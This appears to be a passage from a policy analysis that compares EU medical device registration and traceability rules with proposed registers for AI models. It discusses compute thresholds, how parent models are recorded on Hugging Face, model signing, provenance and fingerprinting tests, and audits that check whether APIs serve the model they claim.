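Compute is a convenient trigger for registration, as it is for the one-third rule, but it is a poor guide to which models matter in 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A register that relied only on a 10²⁶ threshold would have missed these models.

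The thresholds for size and data would not necessarily help. Take a model that uses 200 billion weights at a time and trains on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its training takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model is below all three general thresholds, with a fifth of the required weights, half the tokens and 60% of the compute. But its compute is six times the AI Act's threshold, so its provider would have to notify the Commission.

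McKernon and colleagues expected the numbers to become outdated. They cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. That makes about three halvings in the 27 months from publication in September 2024 to December 2026, so a level of ability that needed 10²⁶ operations then would need roughly 10²⁵ now. On those estimates, the AI Act's threshold now corresponds to about the level of ability the proposal targeted, and in another two years it will also be too high.

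Under the fourth condition, a model far below 10²⁶ operations would still qualify if tests had shown that it makes cyberattacks easier, and many current frontier models would probably qualify this way. But the proposal doesn't require developers to run any particular test. A developer that never tested for cyber abilities could truthfully say that nobody had demonstrated them, and so would have less to report than a more careful competitor.

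Device law avoids this problem because it has no such threshold. Wheelchairs and pacemakers both go into EUDAMED, and a device's risk determines how much information the manufacturer must supply. A model register could work similarly, with a short entry for every general-purpose model that a company sells or publishes above a low compute threshold, and a longer one where tests or wide use suggest danger. McKernon and colleagues worry about filling a register with thousands of harmless models. That is a good reason to require evaluation reports only for the riskiest models, but a name, owner, parent model and hash take very little time to record.

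### Secrecy, security and models that never go on sale

Developers object that a register would expose their secrets. Training data and architecture are among their main advantages over competitors, and disclosing data sources can invite copyright suits. McKernon and colleagues respond by asking for general descriptions and limiting access to approved officials. The public could check only whether a model is registered. This protects developers but shuts out hospitals and independent researchers who might notice an error. EUDAMED is more open, yet its UDI database excludes confidential product information, so a model register could likewise publish versions while keeping training methods secret.

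The security objection is more serious, because the database could become a target. The proposal suggests collecting information on successful attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which would be useful to a criminal. Governments don't always protect their files well. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. They would leave out the locations of data centres and apply established security standards to the rest. They also note that governments already hold sensitive records on nuclear plants and chemical factories.

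Keeping the dangerous material out of the register would be a simpler protection. EUDAMED doesn't contain a pacemaker's full technical file, which stays with the manufacturer until an authority or notified body needs it. A model register could likewise list the model's identifier and who has its test results. A thief would get only that list, but officials would have to wait for the details in an emergency.

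The third objection is that a register of released models doesn't cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. Such a model could cause harm if it escaped control during testing or if someone stole its weights. McKernon and colleagues accept this but would still start with public release. They argue that earlier entries would be less reliable, because the developer wouldn't yet know the model's abilities or final compute, and that many experimental models never reach the public. They want governments to eventually cover earlier stages of development, as the FDA does by requiring drug companies to register before clinical trials.

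The AI Act's notification duty can begin during training, but it is less certain whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, while Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Device law suggests a way to cover these models without treating every experiment as a product. A pacemaker in a clinical trial doesn't need a UDI, but EUDAMED is meant to have a record of the trial. Similarly, an AI laboratory could register a large training run and name the person responsible for it, then add the snapshots it uses internally. The entry could start short and grow as the laboratory learned what the model could do. The EU has not yet shown that it can run such a register for devices. BASG, the Austrian regulator, lists EUDAMED's clinical investigations module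 as still under development.

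## Following copies and derivatives after release

A register can confirm that a version of a pacemaker or an AI model exists, but finding its copies requires other records. Device law requires a few high-risk implants to be traced to the patient, and most other products only as far as a hospital or shop. For models that anyone can download, the nearest equivalent is an optional note in which the uploader names the parent model. About 29% of models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have a usable note.

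### From the factory to the patient

Suppose an American company makes a pacemaker, an importer brings it into the EU, a distributor buys it, and a hospital in Graz implants it. Article 25 of the European Union's device regulation requires each company to be able to tell the authorities who supplied the pacemaker to it and whom it supplied. An investigator can trace the route by asking each company for the next name, so no company has to know the whole route. Because the pacemaker is an implant, the companies must keep this information available for at least 15 years after the last such device goes on the market.

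Pacemakers are in class III, so under Article 27 the companies and the hospital must also store the UDI, which includes the serial number. Article 27 doesn't mention the patient's name, but Article 18 links the patient to the device through an implant card. The manufacturer lists the device's name, model, serial and batch numbers and UDI on the card, along with its own contact details. The hospital adds the patient's identity and gives the patient the card. A sample card in a European Commission factsheet shows a "PM-5503 Pacer Advanced" with its UDI-DI and serial number. A patient who hears about faulty batteries can check the card without waiting for the hospital to search its files.

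Few devices are traced this closely. Governments must encourage hospitals to store UDIs for devices other than class III implants, but they don't have to require it. Article 25 covers sales to companies, hospitals and health professionals, so a pharmacy doesn't have to record who bought a thermometer. Sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws, plates and several other small implants don't need an implant card.

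The card rule also leaves a gap for older products. MedTech Europe (2021) told hospitals that the rule covers only devices certified under the MDR and isn't retrospective. Manufacturers can sell some devices with older certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro*. Two patients who get implants in the same week may therefore receive different records.

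Tracing medical devices relies on the device being a physical object. A pacemaker is expensive to make, so its manufacturer counts every one. Each sale involves a delivery, which leaves an invoice and reduces the seller's stock. A hospital that buys one pacemaker can't quickly make thousands of copies and give them to strangers.

### Who answers for an altered device

Under Article 16 of the European Union's medical device regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already sold by its manufacturer, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. For example, a dealer who fits infusion pumps with faster motors needs a technical file, a UDI and a registration. Anyone who sells a device under their own name also takes on these duties, unless the label identifies the original manufacturer and that company agrees to remain responsible.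 The "may affect" test is easier to meet than the one-third compute threshold for people who modify AI models.

A distributor can translate the instructions or change the outer packaging without becoming the manufacturer. It must still state what it did, give its name and address, notify the manufacturer and the national authority 28 days in advance, and have a notified body's certificate for its quality system. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would remove the certificate and advance notice requirements. If a distributor opens packaging that keeps a device sterile, the law presumes that this has harmed the device.

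The medical device rule most similar to declaring a parent model covers single-use devices. Where national law allows the practice, a company that cleans and resells used catheters counts as their manufacturer. Its name replaces the original manufacturer's on the label, but the original manufacturer's name must stay in the instructions. An investigator can therefore see who is responsible for the catheter now and who first made it.

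Device law also has a rule that would suit the adapters people load alongside a model. Under Article 23, a replacement part that significantly changes a device's performance counts as a device itself. By the same reasoning, an adapter that removes a model's refusals would need its own identifying code and a maker responsible for it.

### Served, published and stolen models

A developer that offers a model only through an API knows where every copy is, so it could easily produce an Article 25 list of the servers that run each snapshot and the customers who use it. In this respect, an API model is easier to trace than a pacemaker. Tracing is harder beyond the direct customers, because the developer deals only with them, and a customer may build a product on the model and sell it to another business that rebrands it.

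Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can compile such a list. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, counting each user at most once a day for a given model. But download counts don't show where a model is running. One download may supply a thousand servers, while another may come from an automated script that fetches an old model and never uses it.

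Many people also get their copy from somebody other than the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Much of their work is compressing models or converting them to other formats so that they run on ordinary computers. These groups resemble distributors that change a device's packaging, except that compression alters the product itself. The presumption about sterile packaging would make sense here too. Regulators could assume that a compressed model behaves differently from the original until somebody tests it.

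Unlike stealing a pacemaker, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft unless the transfer appears in its security logs. If investigators later seized an unaltered copy, its hash would match the developer's. But the thief could run the model behind an API under another name, where outsiders can't compute a hash. Article 16 would make the thief legally responsible, but that achieves little if nobody can find the thief.

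### How many open models name a parent

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but *modelDNA* points out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 30% of the roughly 1.5 million models then on the site specified a parent. They want researchers to build a "Model Atlas", a map in which each point is a model and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning or merging. Software would fill in the missing arrows by examining the models.

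Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. They first checked the tags that name a parent, then several other fields, and found a valid link to a parent for 750,495 models, or about 29%. The site had grown by roughly a million models, but the share with a known parent had apparently not improved.

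Some of the other 1.8 million models were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, but an investigator can't tell them from models whose uploaders left the field blank.

Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 compressed models and 14,455 merges among the derivatives in their final network. An adapter contains none of its parent's weights and is useless without them, so its settings file normally names the model that the software has to load. This may help explain why adapters are the largest group. Parent records are likely to be most complete where software needs them to run and writes them automatically.

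Declared links alone show that a model can have many generations of derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees for 1.86 million Hugging Face models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned ones, and only two of the fine-tuned models had children of their own. Some other families ran to nearly 40 generations. These trees leave out every derivative whose maker didn't record the link.

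A parent's name sometimes survives in the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a simple test on 2,055 cases with a known parent. The dataset left out the structured parent field, so the researchers searched the remaining text for model names and guessed the first one. They were right 54% of the time. A more elaborate method, which learned from the network of links between models, ranked the right parent first in only 44% of cases. However, all these models had a recorded parent, so their makers were probably more careful than average.

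### What gets lost on the way

Licences are a good test of whether a label can survive copying, because many legally require people to pass something on. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15%. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to looser ones. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

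If each step independently carried a 15% chance of losing the original licence, only about 44% of models would still have it after five generations (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

Where a parent model and its derivative both have a model card, Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative's is about half as long on average. About 30% of derivatives have a card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". That isn't necessarily bad for tracing, since a program set up to insert the parent's name will do so every time. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues found that more than half had none, perhaps because the two studies treated nearly empty cards differently.

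Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced models into the software that uses them. They searched public GitHub code for the names of Hugging Face models, then checked that each program loaded the model. This is the closest anyone has come to an Article 25 record for open models, although the method can't find private or commercial products. They assembled 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence.

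Licences written specifically for AI, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used the programming model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's type of licence. These aren't necessarily violations, because a program that downloads StarCoder when it runs may legitimately have a separate licence for its own code. But someone reading that licence would learn nothing about the restrictions on the model the program uses.

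*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by much the same team, found that 95.8% of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the licence text. When a model came with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. A copyright notice is about as simple as a parent label can be, just a line of text naming whoever made the original. Developers would probably keep a model identifier little more often if they had to copy it by hand.

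### One release, four steps later

A hypothetical example shows what each kind of record can contribute. A laboratory publishes Heron, a model with 70 billion weights. The laboratory puts an assigned code in the file's metadata, as a manufacturer would put a UDI on a pump, and lists the file's hash on its website. When asked for a child's dose of a painkiller, Heron sometimes gives the adult dose.

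A volunteer compresses Heron to a quarter of its size and publishes the result. A programmer in Lyon fine-tunes the compressed model on doctors' letters, saves it as a complete new model and calls it Scribe. A hobbyist then averages Scribe's weights with those of Egret, an unrelated fine-tune of the same shape, to make Heronry. A company runs Heronry on its own servers inside PracticeMate, a product that drafts letters for family doctors, and one of those letters contains the wrong dose.

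| Stage | UDI-style label | Hash | Declared parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron as released | Names the exact version | Matches the laboratory's | None needed |
| Compressed Heron | Missing, or still names the uncompressed version | New; identifies the volunteer's file if he lists it | Usually clear from the file's name |
| Scribe | Probably missing | New; no resemblance to either earlier hash | Perhaps only in a settings file |
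| Heronry | Missing, or one parent's code | New | Useful only if it names both parents |
| PracticeMate | The company's own, if any | Outsiders can't compute it | Customers don't see it |

If the compression program copies the label unchanged, the label becomes misleading, because an investigator would believe that the laboratory had tested the compressed file. Under the device rule on software versions, the compressed model would need a new UDI-DI if compression affected its performance. The program would then have to request one and record the old code beside it.

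Scribe's card doesn't mention Heron, but its settings file may. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes searching such files for a field that can record the starting model. In Scribe's file, that field might contain Heron's full name or, if the programmer had already downloaded the model, just the name of a folder on her computer. The paper treats the results of these searches as unverified until researchers can match them to a real model.

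The merge causes the most trouble for tracing. Suppose the hobbyist lists only Egret as Heronry's parent, because more people have heard of it. The record is accurate but incomplete, and it leads the investigator to a model that doesn't have the fault. If the field were blank, she would at least know to keep looking.

An authority that obtains PracticeMate's model file can still match its hash to Heronry's public page and identify which file the company used, even if the company renamed it. From there, the authority has to follow the declared parents back to Heron. The full route has four links: PracticeMate to Heronry, Heronry to Scribe, Scribe to compressed Heron, and compressed Heron to the original. If each person records a link correctly 80% of the time, the route is complete 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With 95% accuracy, it is complete 81% of the time. When a link is missing, the authority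 has to look in the weights for signs that one model descends from another.

The laboratory has the opposite problem. If it discovers the fault first, it needs to find Heron's descendants, but a parent record only shows which model a descendant came from. A site such as Hugging Face can reverse the declared links and list each model's children, but PracticeMate wouldn't be on the list because the company never uploaded anything.

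### A commercial product with an unnamed parent

Something similar happened in March 2026, though without any harm to patients. Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had built it on someone else's. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging server and read the model's name in a request:

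`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that not mentioning the base model was a mistake.

The name in that request included the parent, the type of training and apparently a date, which is more than many model cards would have given Fynn. Fynn could read it only because of an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. If Cursor had done that, nobody would have found the parent this way.

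The request also happened to pass through the user's own computer. In the earlier sepsis example, the hospital sends its notes to the German company, whose server then contacts the model. A doctor with the same debugging tools would see only the request to the company.

Composer 2 also shows that naming a parent model doesn't establish how much of the product came from it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is a different claim. If eWeek's version is right, Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's, or about nine times the Commission's threshold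 for modifiers.

Cursor would therefore count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's guidelines if it sold Composer 2 in the EU. The Commission's documentation form has a field for the parent model, but the form isn't public, so a programmer using Cursor still wouldn't see which model it named. Kimi K2.5's licence goes further, requiring commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

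Cursor has been more open since then. It published its training method for Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5's weights.

### Why distillation breaks the trail

The people in these examples all started from a model's weights, however much they changed the model. In distillation, a "student" model instead learns only from the outputs of a "teacher".

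Suppose both models are completing the sentence "The nurse took him to the…". The teacher gives "ward" a probability of 0.7, "clinic" 0.2 and "car" 0.1. The student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A common way to measure the mismatch is

L = −Σ p × ln(q),

where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. Here L is about 1.00. It would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce L over billions of words. If the teacher's API returns only text, the developer can instead train the student to reproduce the teacher's written answers.

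In both cases, the student starts from random numbers or a third model's weights, so an investigator has none of the teacher's weights to compare and no copied file to hash. The published maps of open models also leave out the link between teacher and student. Horwitz and colleagues draw an arrow only where someone turned one model's weights into another's, and the four types of descent that Wei and colleagues count don't include distillation. If a developer fine-tunes an open model on answers from a rival's model, these maps can show the open model as the parent but not the rival's model.

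Requiring developers to declare a model's parent could still work if they also had to name any teacher models, whose answers were used to train it. Otherwise, an investigator has to rely on training data records, which are scarce. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their datasets. Even a declared dataset may contain millions of answers without stating which model wrote them. The teacher's developer may find in its logs that a customer requested an unusual number of answers, but whoever trained the new model could have spread the requests over many accounts or used answers someone else had already published.

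If a company buys a rival's infusion pump, measures its performance and designs a new pump to match, device law treats the result as a new device with a new manufacturer, not a descendant of the rival's pump. The technical file has to list the rival's pump only as a similar product, unless the company relies on that pump's clinical data, in which case it must show that the two pumps are equivalent. A comparable rule for AI could cover developers who train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, requiring them to name the teacher whenever they cite its safety tests as evidence for the student.

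That rule would miss developers who run their own tests and never mention the teacher. A student model trained on Heron's medical answers could also learn its dosing error, and the laboratory would have no list of developers to warn.

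## Testing whether a model matches its record

If a dealer relabels an infusion pump as a better pump, an inspector can still open it and compare it with the drawings in the technical file. Someone who has an AI model's weights can examine them too, though they are only a long list of numbers. The German sepsis company in the earlier example receives only text from an API, so it can't tell from the model's name alone whether the right model produced an answer.

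### Signing a model's files

Anyone who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature makes such a swap much harder to hide. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and the hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different file.

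Large models usually come as many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes software that hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer then signs. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a signature against a claimed identity and the login service that confirms it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A specification followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model-sharing sites, which would help because few hobbyists will sign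 files by hand. That autumn, the software was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early stage of development (Sigstore, 2025, *model-signing 1.1.1*).

A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key signed exactly these files. It doesn't carry over to the model's derivatives. When the volunteer in the Heron example compresses the model, the laboratory's signature no longer matches the file, just as it wouldn't if a criminal had tampered with the weights. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature identifies only the volunteer.

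The Coalition for Secure AI therefore describes two further levels of signing. The second links a model's signature to those of the models and data that went into it. At the third, developers sign structured statements that a company's software can check against the company's rules. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists what the statements could cover: the versions of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the settings, the type of chip and the training logs. In this 2026 scheme, the developer binds the statements to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach them to a different model. But a developer can still sign a false statement, and a signature would not have made the implant maker PIP's records accurate.

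An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its datasets, parent models, licences and software. It resembles the list of key parts and raw materials in a device's technical file. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first developed for ordinary software. Sharif points out that both can record a model's ancestry but provide no way to verify it cryptographically, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not an adopted standard.

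The lists also depend on what developers disclose. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials from public Hugging Face pages and found that they had all the required structure but limited information specific to AI. Software can't supply the name of a dataset that the developer never mentioned.

### Looking for a parent in a model's answers

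When the written record is missing, an investigator can look in a model's behaviour for signs that it was derived from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, and the test relies on this.

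Suppose the authority investigating PracticeMate suspects that Scribe descends from Heron. It sends the same 3,000 random prompts to both models and records only the first token of each reply. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would complete the same way. The similarity score is the share of prompts for which the two first tokens match.

A score of 50% means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The authority therefore compares Scribe with a set of control models that are certainly not its ancestors. If the closest control agrees with Scribe on 46% of prompts, Heron leads it by four percentage points. If Heron were no closer to Scribe than that control, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tries with 3,000 prompts, but about one time in six with 300. Heron must score higher than every control, and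 the test adjusts its thresholds for the number of comparisons to keep the overall risk of a chance result below 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs (its recall). On a benchmark of models with under a billion weights, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test also picked up weaker resemblances between unrelated models. Using 500 prompts chosen to be more revealing gave similar accuracy to using 3,000 random ones.

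The choice of controls matters more. With four random controls instead of all 57 on that benchmark, precision fell below 10%. Two medical models can resemble each other just because both are medical, so an investigator needs medical controls. The precision figures may also overstate how well the test would work in practice, since almost three quarters of the models in the benchmark were derivatives. A search for Heron's descendants among a million mostly unrelated models would probably produce a larger share of false alarms.

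The test can also fail on merges and near-identical versions, because it identifies a candidate as the parent only if that candidate is significantly more similar to the model than every other candidate. A merge such as Heronry might resemble Heron and Egret about equally, so the test would identify neither. The same could happen if the candidates included both Heron and its compressed version. To avoid this, the investigator would have to test one candidate at a time and leave its close relatives out of the controls.

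The models in these trials had at most 4 billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. *Stemma* (2026) extends this kind of testing to models of up to 14 billion weights, including merged and distilled ones, and uses only 40 questions for each suspected parent.

### Looking for a parent in the weights

An authority that obtains the model file can use a stronger test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order in the file does not affect the model's answers. Two separately trained models start from different random numbers, so the 12th unit in one does not correspond to the 12th in the other. Fine-tuning alters the units but normally keeps them in the same order.

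*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect whether two models share an origin. Software pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With ten units, all ten pairs would be in the same positions by chance about once in 3.6 million tries.

Among 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight design, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, and the test found all 69. One of the models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used for the original Llama 2. Measured by tokens, that exceeds the one-third threshold in the Commission's rule for downstream modifiers, so the test can still identify a model's parent after a modification large enough to make the modifier a new provider. The test also confirmed that Miqu,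 a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random starting weights, and the test correctly classified them as independent despite the shared data.

This version works only if both models have the same design, and someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat it. A second version handles many disguises and changes of design, but without the same mathematical guarantee against false alarms. It could identify which layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model Meta had used to start the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

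Weight-based methods also did well in *Training Leaves Traces*, which compared methods on 45 pairs of small language models with known ancestry. Three of these methods separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. Two methods that compare the models' internal activity scored 0.99 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A shared origin doesn't show which model came first. If two companies each fine-tuned Heron, their models would be related even though neither copied the other, so an investigator still needs release dates or training records. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so this test would not flag a model distilled from Heron, even if it had learned Heron's dosing error.

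### Fingerprints put in before release

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it, before publishing it, to give secret responses to particular prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) pair ordinary-looking prompts with unusual but sensible replies.

Given the prompt "For breakfast my grandmother always made", the model might assign "porridge" a probability of 0.5, "toast" 0.2 and "eggs" 0.15, which together pass a threshold of 0.8. The method then picks at random from the next three most likely words, perhaps "pancakes", "muesli" and "kippers". If it picks "muesli", the developer trains the model to give that answer. Earlier methods used completely random replies, which distorted the model more, and performance dropped noticeably after about 256 fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 fingerprints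 to a model with 8 billion weights without a significant loss of performance.

Fine-tuning erases some of the fingerprints. When the researchers inserted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, over 60% survived. That is enough for identification if the investigator checks many of them. An unrelated model should give the chosen reply to at most a third of the prompts on average, since the developer picked it secretly from three candidates. If M is the number of prompts and m the number of matches, the probability of a false identification is at most

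exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²).

The limit is less than one in a million with 60 matches out of 100, but it is 24% with 6 out of 10, which would be too high to be useful in court.

A fingerprint may become public once an investigator has used it, and anyone hiding a model can then watch for it. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each fingerprint works only once. If each check used 100 fingerprints, a set of 24,576 would last about 245 checks.

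Fingerprints could also identify an individual copy, which a software UDI can't do. A developer that gives its weights to a limited number of companies can put a different set of fingerprints in each copy, much like a serial number on a pacemaker. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, the researchers could almost always identify at least one culprit, even when three recipients worked together to avoid detection. Each copy needed about 500 fingerprints. This method doesn't work for a public release, where everybody downloads the same file.

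The developer has to insert the fingerprints before release, so the method doesn't work for models already in circulation. It also proves little unless the developer can show it chose the pairs beforehand, for example by giving a regulator a hash of the list. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests newer fingerprints against pruning and against merges in which the marked model contributes 10% to 90%. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a determined attacker can defeat inserted fingerprints while keeping most of the model's performance, so they are more useful for finding careless copying than deliberate theft.

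### Checking what an API serves

Customers of an API want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) approaches this by comparing a collection of text from the API with one from a trusted copy of the model.

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the test can't simply look for identical replies. Instead it lines up pairs of replies and counts the positions where they have the same character. It then calculates

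difference = (average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the API's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two).

If two trusted replies typically share 12 characters, two API replies also share 12, but a trusted reply and an API reply share only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both collections came from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the software can pool the two collections, split them at random many times, and count how often the difference is at least 6.

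With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test typically detected compression or hidden watermarks 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 services from nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. Compression or different software could cause such differences, so the result doesn't show that the 11 services used the wrong model, but some differed from Meta's weights by as much as an entirely different model would.

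Later audits looked at resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models on each of three services, comparing the replies to a library of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the identity check. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model.

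In tests on services whose real model the team knew, the identity check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, about one of 24 honest services would fail, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But Zhang and colleagues say that a match with another model is evidence of substitution, though not proof, and that a service that passes could later change models.

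The medical results show that a service can pass an identity check and still perform much worse than the official API. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The team couldn't determine the cause. A sepsis company using such a service couldn't rely on its earlier test results, even though the model had the right name and passed the identity check.

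Newer methods try to separate substitutions from honest differences in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often its audit raised an alarm after different changes:

| Change behind the API | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Slightly different randomness setting | 8% |
| Much higher randomness | 30% |
| No randomness | 60% |
| Reasoning effort changed between minimum and high | 61% |
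| Different model | 78% |

Under device law, the 61% isn't entirely a mistake, since a change in reasoning effort can require a new UDI-DI. An auditor who wants to accuse a company of swapping models should count these alarms as errors, but the sepsis company would want to know about every one.

A dishonest provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some of its replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the hard case, because the provider saves money while leaving most answers untouched. If a provider redirects 5% of requests, a sample of 250 replies will contain only about 12 from the cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of substituted replies and tests its method on 16 models from ten families.

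Each of these comparisons needs a trustworthy reference. For an open model, that can be the published weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) that takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy, then checks whether the API's replies rank among the local ones as they would if both came from the same model. For a closed model, only the developer has the weights, so the best reference is usually the developer's API. Comparing against it can expose a dishonest reseller but can't show that the developer is running the snapshot it names.

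The sepsis company can still watch for changes. It could save several hundred of the model's replies when it validates its product and compare new ones with them every week. If each check had a 1% risk of a false alarm, the company would investigate a false alarm about once every two years. As with a system fingerprint, the company couldn't tell from a real alarm what had changed.

It would be better if every answer carried a signature tied to a model version, and the hospital could store that signature with the patient's notes. Sharif's draft proposes this but says no production system provides it. The provider would also need trustworthy software or hardware to produce the signatures, since otherwise it could attach one version's signature to another model's answers.

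### Proving how a model was trained

Claims about training are the hardest to check. If Heron's laboratory states that it used only licensed medical texts, nobody can confirm that from the finished weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else of which data produced a set of weights. They also wanted it to cover the amount of computing used in training, which would let regulators check the figures behind the AI Act's thresholds.

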